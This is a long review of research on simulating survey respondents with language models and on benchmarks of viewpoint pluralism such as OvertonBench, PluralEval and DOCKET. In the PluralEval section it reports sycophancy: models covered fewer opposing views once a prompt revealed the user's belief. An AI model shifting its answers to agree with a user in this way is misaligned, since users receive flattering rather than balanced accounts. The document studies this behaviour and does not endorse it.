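A simulated population can match the real one on every question and still combine the answers incorrectly. Suppose residents split 50/50 on car-free streets and 50/50 on parking charges. If the two opinions have a correlation of 0.2, 40% of residents support one policy and oppose the other. If a simulation triples the correlation to 0.6, only 20% do. A benchmark that compares one question at a time would give this simulation a perfect score, even though half of the people with mixed views are missing.

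*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports errors of this kind in simulations of three US surveys. The persona prompts listed each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows each result as a multiple of the human value, alongside the result for a second human sample.

| Measure | Second human sample | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
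|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 0.98–1.08 | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 0.98–1.09 | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 1.00–1.04 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 1.01–1.20 | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |

Sampling noise cannot explain the models' figures, because the second human sample never came close to them. The simulated partisans followed their party's line on issues as different as climate policy and veterans' health care. Political scientists have long found that most real citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are found mostly among people who follow politics closely.

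GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme results, but Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey. It also answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss in Europe. They calculated the effective number of independent dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if their 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if one opinion determined all the others. The number was 9.7 for people and between 5.0 and 5.3 for the two models.

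When the prompt doesn't mention a party, models may get the direction of group differences wrong. Jang, Min and colleagues gave their Korean personas eight policy questions with two positions each and compared the results with national surveys. The six models' average errors ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of survey respondents. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference right 49 times and reversed it 51 times (the rest were ties). No other model got more than 51 right.

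The forced choice between two positions does not explain these errors. On the seven questions that allowed a comparison, GPT-6-sol's average error was 29 points with the forced choice and 31 points with the original questionnaire. A set of US personas did no better. On abortion, 97% of them took a position that 61% of Americans hold.

The same study built personas from real respondents to a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors, this time including the party each respondent supported. The models then usually identified which of two groups was more in favour. But the share of all personas in favour ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, while the real figure was 57%.

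Letting personas debate did not make them more representative. On the eight policy questions, groups of six GPT-6-sol personas started evenly divided, and on six of the seven questions with enough personas on each side, they ended with a clear majority. Their answers shifted almost as much when they couldn't see what the others had written. In the reactor poll, 59% of the real panel supported finishing the reactors after three days of discussion, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority against it.

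Simulations also do not always exaggerate political divisions. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had open models choose between the same pairs of policy proposals as 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. They placed people and simulated participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who made similar choices close together. In the main comparisons, the positions of the simulated participants had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance, and the distance between left and right was smaller than among people.

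Some of the political errors arose because the prompt gave each person's position on a left-right scale as a number without explaining what the ends of the scale meant. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then labeled the ends as extreme left and extreme right. For Qwen3-32B in Chile, the correlation between the human and simulated left-right divisions over the proposals rose from −0.44 to 0.41, so the model had partly reversed left and right before the change. The labels also made the divisions more human-like in France and Brazil. But agreement with individuals improved by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and the simulated participants remained far too similar to one another, with those in Chile becoming even more alike.

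### What richer personas and other remedies achieve

Bang, Kim and Min tested raising the sampling temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and giving each persona a backstory. They found that these remedies weakened the links between issues mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. In one of the three surveys, people had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. For Qwen personas with these remedies, 15% to 18% of answers moved, so a researcher would see opinion changes that had not happened.

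The Latent-Predisposition Personas method gives each persona stable reasons to differ from others in the same party. For each persona, a program randomly draws a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to the persona's party. One persona is a strong Democrat whose views on taxes are "noticeably more conservative" than those of people with similar politics. Personas less interested in politics differ from their party more often.

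The method then sharpens the model's probabilities so that each persona answers consistently, and adjusts the answers to match the real totals for each party. The table shows results for Qwen on a survey of 14 questions. Every kind of persona gets the same adjustment to party totals. Correlation error measures how far the correlations between questions are from the human ones. Consistency is the agreement between a persona's repeated answers, divided by the same figure for people.

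| Respondents | Correlation error | Consistency | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Traits only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Traits and instruction about mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Traits and first-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Traits only, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

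Personas with an instruction or a backstory have slightly lower correlation errors, but only because their random answers weaken every correlation. Among personas that answer about as consistently as people do, the new method has by far the lowest error. At this level of consistency, it had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey, although its error was never as low as a second human sample's. With GPT-6.1 Sol, where sharpening was not possible, the instruction about mixed views worked better than the new method when both used the party totals (1.91 against 2.22).

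The new method adds disagreement at random, so it cannot reveal which real people dissent or why. It also needs each party's real answers to every question, which a researcher would have to get from a survey. It may therefore be useful for trying out a questionnaire or a statistical analysis, but it cannot replace surveying real people.

A different remedy is to base personas on real people's behaviour. Lee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write profiles from film reviews, shopping records or answers to other surveys, and then had each persona state percentages. On the US General Social Survey, telling the model one trait, such as "You are male", gave a total variation distance of 0.151 from people. The behavioural profiles all did worse, with distances between 0.163 and 0.192, partly because the program had to guess each person's demographic group. With the correct groups, the distance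 for profiles from one survey fell from 0.184 to 0.159, still slightly worse than the single trait.

Profiles did help when they drew on the same survey, though the gain was small given how detailed they were. Lee and colleagues gave the model a person's demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions, then simulated the rest. The average distance was 0.134 with the profiles, compared with 0.149 for the single trait, and the profiles did better in all three random splits of the questions.

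*Demographic Pluralism* reports the usual distance and a second one that excludes the most popular answer. The second distance shows whether a method gives probability to the right minority views or spreads it indiscriminately. The method it proposes reduced both distances on questions without a dominant answer. On questions where most people agree, the method's predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of other methods, so it did not add disagreement to every question.

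### Using simulations alongside real respondents

The strongest case for simulation treats it as a supplement to a survey. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as a number of people. If $\theta_k$ is the true share for answer $k$, a random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $V/n$, where $V=\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$. If the model's mean squared error over many questions is $G$, it is worth

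$$r=\frac{V}{G}$$

respondents, with $V$ averaged over the same questions. A researcher can then combine the model's prediction $c$ with the result $\bar{x}$ from $n$ real people:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{n\bar{x}+rc}{n+r}$$

The combined estimate is as accurate on average as a sample of $n+r$ people.

On 961 questions from older surveys, each of 16 models was worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, each was worth 7 to 49, probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. All 16 models combined were worth only 25 respondents on the older surveys, because they made largely the same errors. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is not a reason to trust them.

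Adding 23 respondents helps a sample of 20 but reduces the typical error of a 1,000-person poll by only about 1%. The larger benefit is for small groups within a poll. On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's unaided estimates of a group's answers were as informative as responses from 27 members of that group. After Bang and colleagues told it the poll's overall result, its estimates were as informative as responses from 163 members. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was only as informative as responses from 15 members.

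Most of this gain comes from cancelling shared errors. Suppose a model predicts that 75% of all residents and 60% of older residents favour broad expansion of car-free streets, but a poll finds 60% support among all residents. The model was 15 points too high overall and was probably too high for older residents too. Subtracting the model's predicted 15-point gap between the groups from the poll's 60% gives an estimate of 45% for older residents. This correction alone raised Claude's worth from 27 to 116.

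These figures support using a model to estimate percentages, not to simulate individuals. Bang and colleagues also tried a panel of 16 personas, which did not consistently beat asking the model for percentages directly. They recommend asking at least a few real people every question, and using full human samples for high-stakes questions, populations with little presence online and any analysis of how opinions correlate. A model's average worth also hides large failures, since a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

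Squared error is also a poor guide to whether a model preserves minority views. If residents split 60/30/10 and a model predicts 65/35/0, its squared error is 0.015 and $V$ is 0.54, so on questions like this the model is as accurate by this measure as a random sample of 36 residents. Such a sample would include someone from the smallest group about 98% of the time, but the model omits that group. Combining the model's prediction with the answers of 36 real people, as the formula recommends, would make the estimate more accurate overall but reduce the expected share of the smallest group from 10% to 5%. Studies of dissent that use this method should therefore also publish the human answers separately.

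Jang, Min and colleagues propose using simulated people to collect arguments, which does not depend on getting the share of people giving each answer right. Over three rounds of debate, their personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The surveys recorded people's positions but not their arguments, so it is unknown whether real citizens would give these reasons.

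## OvertonBench and PluralEval: whether one answer covers the range of views

The tests described so far compare how often a model gives each answer. Overton pluralism instead requires every answer to present all the reasonable viewpoints. To test this, researchers have to find out which viewpoints people hold and then check how many of them a single answer includes.

### How OvertonBench scores an answer

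OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asks people directly whether they feel represented.

1. The researchers chose 60 questions. Fifteen are about US politics and come from Model Slant, an earlier study of how biased people find models' answers. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries wrote for language models, such as "Is piracy theft?"
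2. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one.
3. Participants wrote their own view in up to 300 characters. They then read eight models' answers and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective.
4. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
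5. A program adapted from Polis, a tool for public consultations, grouped people who had voted alike. Each group, or cluster, counts as one viewpoint.
6. An answer represents a cluster if its members' average rating is at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented".

A model's coverage of a question is the share of clusters that its answer represents:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{K_x}\sum_{k=1}^{K_x}\mathbf{1}\{\bar r_k\ge 4\}$$

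Here $K_x$ is the number of clusters on question $x$, $\bar r_k$ is the average rating in cluster $k$, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its share of the participants.

Suppose the residents form clusters of 60%, 30% and 10%. An answer that represents only the largest cluster scores 1/3 unweighted and 0.6 weighted. An answer that represents only the two smaller ones scores 2/3 and 0.4. The unweighted score counts small clusters as much as large ones, while the weighted score measures the share of residents the answer represents.

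Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the unweighted and weighted scores with a question on limiting carbon emissions. Respondents formed three clusters: 49 people wanted strict rules, three wanted rules balanced against economic growth, and eight wanted no regulation. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini favored strict rules and represented only the cluster of 49, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.82 weighted. The answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favored a balance and represented only the cluster of three, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.05 weighted.

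### What the eight models scored

The table gives the scores after an adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All questions | All, weighted | Political | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
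| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The paper summarises the first column as 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer left about three in five viewpoints unrepresented. The order of the models means little, because only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average. The order also depends on the questions, as DeepSeek V3 came last on the political ones and first on the rest.

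A model whose answers each represented exactly one cluster would score 0.169. If a cluster counts as represented when at least one of the eight models satisfied it, the score is 0.687. So the models together expressed many more of the viewpoints than any single model did, though each cluster also had eight chances to pass the cut-off.

An answer that represented only the largest cluster on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The models often failed to represent even the most common viewpoint. On gun control, seven of the eight models represented none of the six clusters, including the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws.

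The cut-off may explain part of this. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of rating an answer 4 and otherwise rates it 3. A cluster of 50 will average about 3.7 and practically never count as represented, while a cluster with one member will count 70% of the time. Yet most people in the cluster of 50 would feel represented, which is all that the paper's formal definition requires. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the scoring with cut-offs down to 3.6, and the top three models stayed the same. The full ranking was less stable, and a typical change in the cut-off reversed the order of about five of the 28 pairs of models.

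### Viewpoints held by one person

Very small clusters strongly affect the unweighted score. The published scores imply that some political questions had many of them, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe them as rare. On gay conversion therapy, one model represented two of the 13 clusters, and these two contained 50 of the 61 participants. That leaves 11 participants for the other 11 clusters, so each must have had one member. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 of the 19 clusters on firing government workers had one member. Even among the four clusters on carbon emissions, one had a single member, and this lowers o4-mini's unweighted score from 0.33 to 0.25.

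A person whose votes fit no group may hold a rare view that the answer should include, or may have voted carelessly. The program can hardly distinguish these cases when each person casts few votes. For example, two people who each voted on ten of 60 statements would have only one or two statements in common on average.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the clusters against participants' votes. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements from their own cluster and disagreed with 6%. For statements from other clusters, they agreed with 49% and disagreed with 38%. This shows that the clusters differ, but the test is partly circular because the program built the clusters from the same votes.

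The clusters also depend on who took part. In a random sample of 60, a view that 1% of the population holds will be absent more than half the time, and the benchmark then can't reward an answer for including it. A sample from another country would produce different clusters. Some of the statements people voted on came from a language model, which wrote the eight that early participants saw on the 45 PRISM questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the scores are "situated measures, not universal truths". They defend the voting method by arguing that it lets participants show which views belong together, instead of leaving this to a language model with its own biases.

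### How good the automated judge is

Surveying 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. For each prediction, Gemini received the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini improved only slightly on a method that used those ratings alone.

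The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's, but this is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. In each test, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the resulting ranking with the fully human one. They then averaged the correlations from the eight tests. The two rankings were bound to be similar because seven of the eight models always kept their human ratings.

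The paper also lists the judge's score for each model. Across all eight models, the Spearman correlation between these scores and the human scores is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement is about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge to choose a shortlist of models for a human study. Three of the judge's top four models were also in people's top four, compared with the two expected on average by chance.

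The judge's scores for later models are therefore weak evidence. On the political questions, it gave three models from 2025 scores of 0.348 (Grok 4), 0.327 (GPT-5.1) and 0.188 (Gemini 3 Pro). Gemini 3 Pro's score was the lowest of the 11 models tested on those questions.

### Pluralism and political neutrality

Model Slant had already measured how much political slant Americans perceived in seven of these models on the same 15 questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and the OvertonScore, meaning that models rated as more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints. For example, o4-mini had the second-strongest perceived slant in the Model Slant study but the highest OvertonScore on political questions.

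They explain that a model can appear neutral by giving one centrist answer that leaves out everyone else's view. On the carbon question, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's balanced answer satisfied three people, while o4-mini's one-sided answer was the only one to satisfy the 49 who wanted strict rules. A model can therefore also gain points by taking a popular side, which Overton pluralism is not supposed to reward. The perfect answer in the paper's example is hypothetical, so it is an open question whether people would feel well represented by an answer that set out all the positions fairly.

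With only seven models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.89 to 0.50. The result is compatible with no relationship, but it does show that a test of neutrality cannot replace a test of coverage.

### PluralEval: viewpoints from online discussions

PluralEval takes its viewpoints from existing discussions instead of recruiting participants. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities that discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal conflict.

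A program splits each comment into single claims. For example, "Expand the car-free streets, but exempt deliveries, and fix the buses first" contains three. The program then groups claims with the same meaning and summarises each group as one viewpoint. An LLM judge decides which viewpoints a model's answer contains. PluralEval reports both coverage, which it calls recall, and validity, which it calls precision.

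Splitting the comments makes matching easier, because a long comment may agree with an answer on one point and disagree on another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had run into this problem early in their project, when they tried small models trained to detect whether one text implies another. These models failed on long texts and on sentences with several claims, so the team turned to human ratings.

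The main finding is that models covered fewer opposing viewpoints when a prompt revealed the user's belief, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test on the threads about personal conflicts, Mundada and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two opinions whose vote totals differed by at least ten. It picked the more popular one 77.4% of the time under a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. OvertonBench can't measure this decline because none of its questions reveal the user's opinion.

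In the published peer reviews, one reviewer asked for evidence that the LLM judge matches viewpoints correctly. Mundada and colleagues then had two people check 100 pairs, half of them matches and half not, and the judge's labels agreed with theirs on 80% (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6). In most of the errors, the judge accepted two opinions as a match when they were on the same topic but differed in substance. If the even split refers to the judge's own labels, close to 40% of the pairs it called matches were wrong, and true coverage is well below the reported figures.

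Mundada and colleagues reply that the leniency affects all models, so comparisons between them still hold. But the comparisons hold only if the leniency affects all models equally, and a long, general answer probably has more chances of a false match than a short, specific one.

The same reviewer pointed out that nobody had shown that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues reply that a rater would have to know every viewpoint in the discussion to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view. Mundada and colleagues did test with people whether the grouped viewpoints are distinct, and raters preferred this grouping to an existing method's 65.5% of the time.

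A different reviewer noted that the sycophancy test counts the viewpoints covered by several answers together, although a user normally reads only one. A single answer must cover fewer viewpoints, perhaps far fewer if each answer takes a different side. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and politically unrepresentative. Mundada and colleagues accept this and plan to describe their results as specific to Reddit. The method would work with any other collection of comments.

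### Why coverage needs a validity check

The OvertonScore does not penalize an answer for adding views that nobody holds, unless the extra material makes readers feel less well represented. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of Overton pluralism requires evidence that people support the views in the answer. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only four on Overton pluralism met their criteria for a defined human reference, and none of those four tested a particular country or subgroup.

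Training makes the problem more serious, because a model can learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering a list of reference viewpoints, and added a smaller reward based on how many of the answer's viewpoints were distinct from one another. For one 3-billion-parameter model, adding the second reward made answer length level off during training instead of continuing to grow, left coverage about the same, and raised the share of distinct viewpoints on one test from 91% to 98%.

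This reduces padding but does not establish validity, since an invented view can still be distinct from the others. A language model wrote the reference viewpoints, and people then reviewed them. On test questions from the same source, the best trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On OvertonBench's questions, where the viewpoints come from people, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 0.441 against 0.428. Part of the trained model's advantage on the first set probably came from familiarity with the kind of viewpoint in the reference list.

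The OvertonBench scores in that study also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge predicts whether a person would feel represented by the answer as a whole. Fu and colleagues argue that this often favours answers with one stance over those with many, which fits the result for o4-mini on carbon emissions. They told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, and not to mark an answer down just for including others.

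Both versions are defensible, but the first measures whether people feel represented, and the second whether their view is present. Someone who wants strict carbon rules might find that position in an answer and still feel that the answer dismissed it. The new scores therefore can't be compared with the old ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 0.424 after training, but this doesn't show that it outperforms DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.417 from people's ratings. Fu and colleagues also used a different judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the instructions. They describe their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

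### Does post-training gather many views into one answer?

Post-training makes a model's repeated answers more alike, but *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that the model need not lose viewpoints. A base model may give one view in each of five short answers, while the post-trained version gives all five in one long answer. The long answers then resemble one another because each contains most of the useful content.

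They compared Llama 2 7B with its post-trained chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The chat version's answers were about 11 times as long, and its repeated answers overlapped roughly twice as much in wording. GPT-4 classified five answers per question from each model as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both.

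On 50 other open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for content that the base model produced and the chat model left out. GPT-4 generally rated the base model's answers as least helpful when they contained the most such content, so post-training seemed to remove mainly irrelevant or badly written material. The base model could also produce answers much like the chat model's if the prompt contained suitable examples and hints, so the ability to write them did not come from post-training.

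OvertonBench's scores fit the first half of this argument. All eight post-trained models scored at least twice the score of a single-viewpoint answer (0.169), so their answers combined several views. The scores do not support the idea that little of value is missing. A "both" answer to a yes-or-no question needs only two positions, but OvertonBench found an average of 7.1 clusters on PRISM questions and 9.6 on political ones. An answer that satisfied one cluster on each side of a political question would cover about a fifth of the clusters.

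The two studies also judge missing content differently. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge what is helpful, and a judge with the same kind of post-training may find an unpopular view unhelpful because it is unpopular. OvertonBench relied on the judgment of people who hold the view. But it tested no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training raised or lowered coverage. To test that, people would need to rate answers from the base and post-trained versions of a model, including several base-model answers read together.

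More coverage is not always an improvement. One of the yes-or-no questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's ark. A model that presents both sides as equally reasonable moves towards "both" in Lake and colleagues' count, but it treats too wide a range of views as reasonable.

### DOCKET: public comments on US regulations

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from 44 agencies in *DOCKET* and built a benchmark from 558 of the proposed rules. A model reads a proposed rule and writes comments on how the rule should change. An LLM judge then compares the model's claims with 43,371 claims by real commenters.

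Coverage here is the share of people's claims that the model also made, and validity is the share of the model's claims that people also made.

| Model and prompt | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5, seven personas | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5, facts from other comments | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, seven personas | 32.5% | 45.6% |

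In the rows with personas, the model wrote as seven kinds of commenter in turn, such as an industry representative or a labour union, and the researchers pooled the results. GPT-5's coverage rose a lot, but for most models the gain came mainly from writing three to six times as many claims, and validity hardly changed. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules instead raised validity and lowered coverage. Spangher and colleagues infer that models lack information about what each group cares about, and that assigning them a persona does not supply it.

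Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on the same topic as a real comment but made a point that no commenter had made. Some of these points may be useful to an agency despite the models' low validity, and they are a problem only if the agency takes them as evidence of what the public thinks. Commenters choose to take part, so even covering all of their claims would not amount to covering the public's views.

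The models agreed with some groups more than others. Where a model and a person made a point about the same thing, Spangher and colleagues counted how often they took the same side. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with labour unions 48%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 47% and 26%. Spangher and colleagues report that other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, so the models are not the only source of this gap. Persona prompts changed the GPT models' agreement with each group by only a few percentage points.

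Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's, while 86% recommended modifying it, compared with 44% of people's. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8% of the model's claims and 5.8% of people's. Three in five of the model's claims were about procedure, compared with about one in six of people's. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of a proposed rule leads the model to write like the lawyers and officials who produce such texts, but they did not test this.

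The models imitated the style of public comments much better than the content. Between 65% and 80% of the stylistic features in their comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in people's comments on the same rule. Generated comments may therefore pass agencies' filters against mass mailings while adding few of the arguments that real commenters make.

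## Comparing model writing with a second human sample

PluralEval and DOCKET split texts into claims before comparing them. Another approach compares whole texts and doesn't need a list of viewpoints. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates that place texts with similar content close together. Researchers can then measure how much of the human texts' region the model's texts also cover.

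### MAUVE and the problem with a single score

An early measure of this kind came from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*. They distinguished two errors: a model can write text that people would hardly ever write, and it can fail to write text that people do write. MAUVE embeds thousands of human and model texts and sorts them into about 500 clusters. This gives a human distribution over the clusters, $P$, and a model distribution, $Q$. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, MAUVE compares each one with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the points

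$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $c$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and it equals 1 when the distributions are identical. Across eight versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human-like the text was.

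In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) attributed this success to the clusters rather than the curve, since older divergences worked about as well on the same clusters. They also found that deleting every "a" and "the" from the texts hardly changed cluster-based scores.

A single score also can't show which of the two errors a model makes. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) used world news and sports articles as the reference. One test set contained only world news, and another contained world news, sports, business and science. MAUVE gave the two sets almost the same score, although the first left out half of the reference topics and the second covered them all.

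They therefore reported precision (the share of model texts that fall in the region of human texts) and recall (the share of human texts that fall in the region of model texts). Chat training raised precision and lowered recall. But *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) had already found that such measures behave oddly on text, for instance by rating unrestricted sampling as the most human-like.

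Recall is sensitive to outliers because it draws a circle around each of the model's texts that extends to its near neighbours. A stray text has distant neighbours, so its circle is huge and may take in many human texts. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), a paper on image generators, had proposed a measure called coverage to deal with such outliers by drawing circles only around the real examples.

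### Coverage and the in-boundary rate

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So apply this idea to writing and add a matched human sample.

1. Split the human texts at random into two samples of equal size, a reference sample $H$ and a held-out sample.
2. Have the model write as many texts as the held-out sample contains. Call these $M$.
3. Embed all the texts, and simplify the coordinates while keeping at least 90% of the variance in the reference sample.
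4. Measure the distance from each reference text to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference sample. The median of these distances is the radius $\varepsilon$.
5. Draw a neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around each reference text and calculate

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\{h\in H: d(h,M)\le\varepsilon\}|}{|H|},\qquad \text{In-boundary rate}=\frac{|\{m\in M: d(m,H)\le\varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from a text to the nearest text in the other set. Coverage is the share of reference texts that have a model text nearby, and the in-boundary rate is the share of model texts that have a reference text nearby. The researchers compute the human baseline by repeating the calculation with the held-out human texts in place of the model's. They average the results over 50 random splits.

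In the paper's example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is similar to two of the human answers and its second is similar to one, so coverage is 3/4. Its third is not similar to any of them, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

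This measure, like the coverage of viewpoints, does not depend on how often a model produces each kind of text. Suppose the residents answer the question about car-free streets in one line, and all answers with the same view lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another. A model that wrote 998 answers in favour of broad expansion and one for each of the other views would have a coverage of 1. The measure is therefore closer to a test of Overton pluralism, applied to many answers together, than to a comparison of answer distributions.

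### How much of the human writing the models reached

Yang and colleagues compared people and models on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words as different from one another as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. The human stories came from the website Archive of Our Own. The five models were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each held-out sample had 2,000 texts, or 500 for the word lists.

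| Measure and task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, rope | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Coverage, word lists | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Coverage, fan fiction | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| In-boundary rate, rope | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| In-boundary rate, word lists | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| In-boundary rate, fan fiction | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

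Every model had lower coverage than the second human sample on every task. Larger models did not consistently do better, and Qwen2.5 7B beat the 32B version on all three tasks at the higher temperature.

Raising the temperature made the models' texts more varied, so they covered more of the human texts but also fell outside the human region more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that texts outside the region may be less useful. However, 7% to 10% of the second human sample's texts were also outside it, which suggests that falling outside is not simply a loss of quality. A model with an in-boundary rate of 0.99 is more conventional than people are. Still, more variety does not always bring high coverage. At the higher temperature, 14% of Ministral 8B's word lists fell outside the region, twice the human rate, yet its coverage was only 0.45.

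The size of the gap depends on the radius. With the radius set at the median distance, the models had on average 40% to 53% of the human sample's coverage. The range was 21% to 36% with the radius at the 25th percentile of distances, and 76% to 82% at the 90th. Average model coverage stayed below human coverage with every radius and with two other embedding models, so it is more certain that a gap exists than how large it is.

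### Unusual texts, larger samples and pooled models

Yang and colleagues also ranked the reference texts from central to peripheral, mainly by how far each was from its neighbours and from the centre of the sample. The next table compares the best model on each task with the second human sample, for all reference texts and for the most peripheral 30%.

| Task | People, all texts | Best model, all texts | People, peripheral texts | Best model, peripheral texts |
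|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Word lists | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
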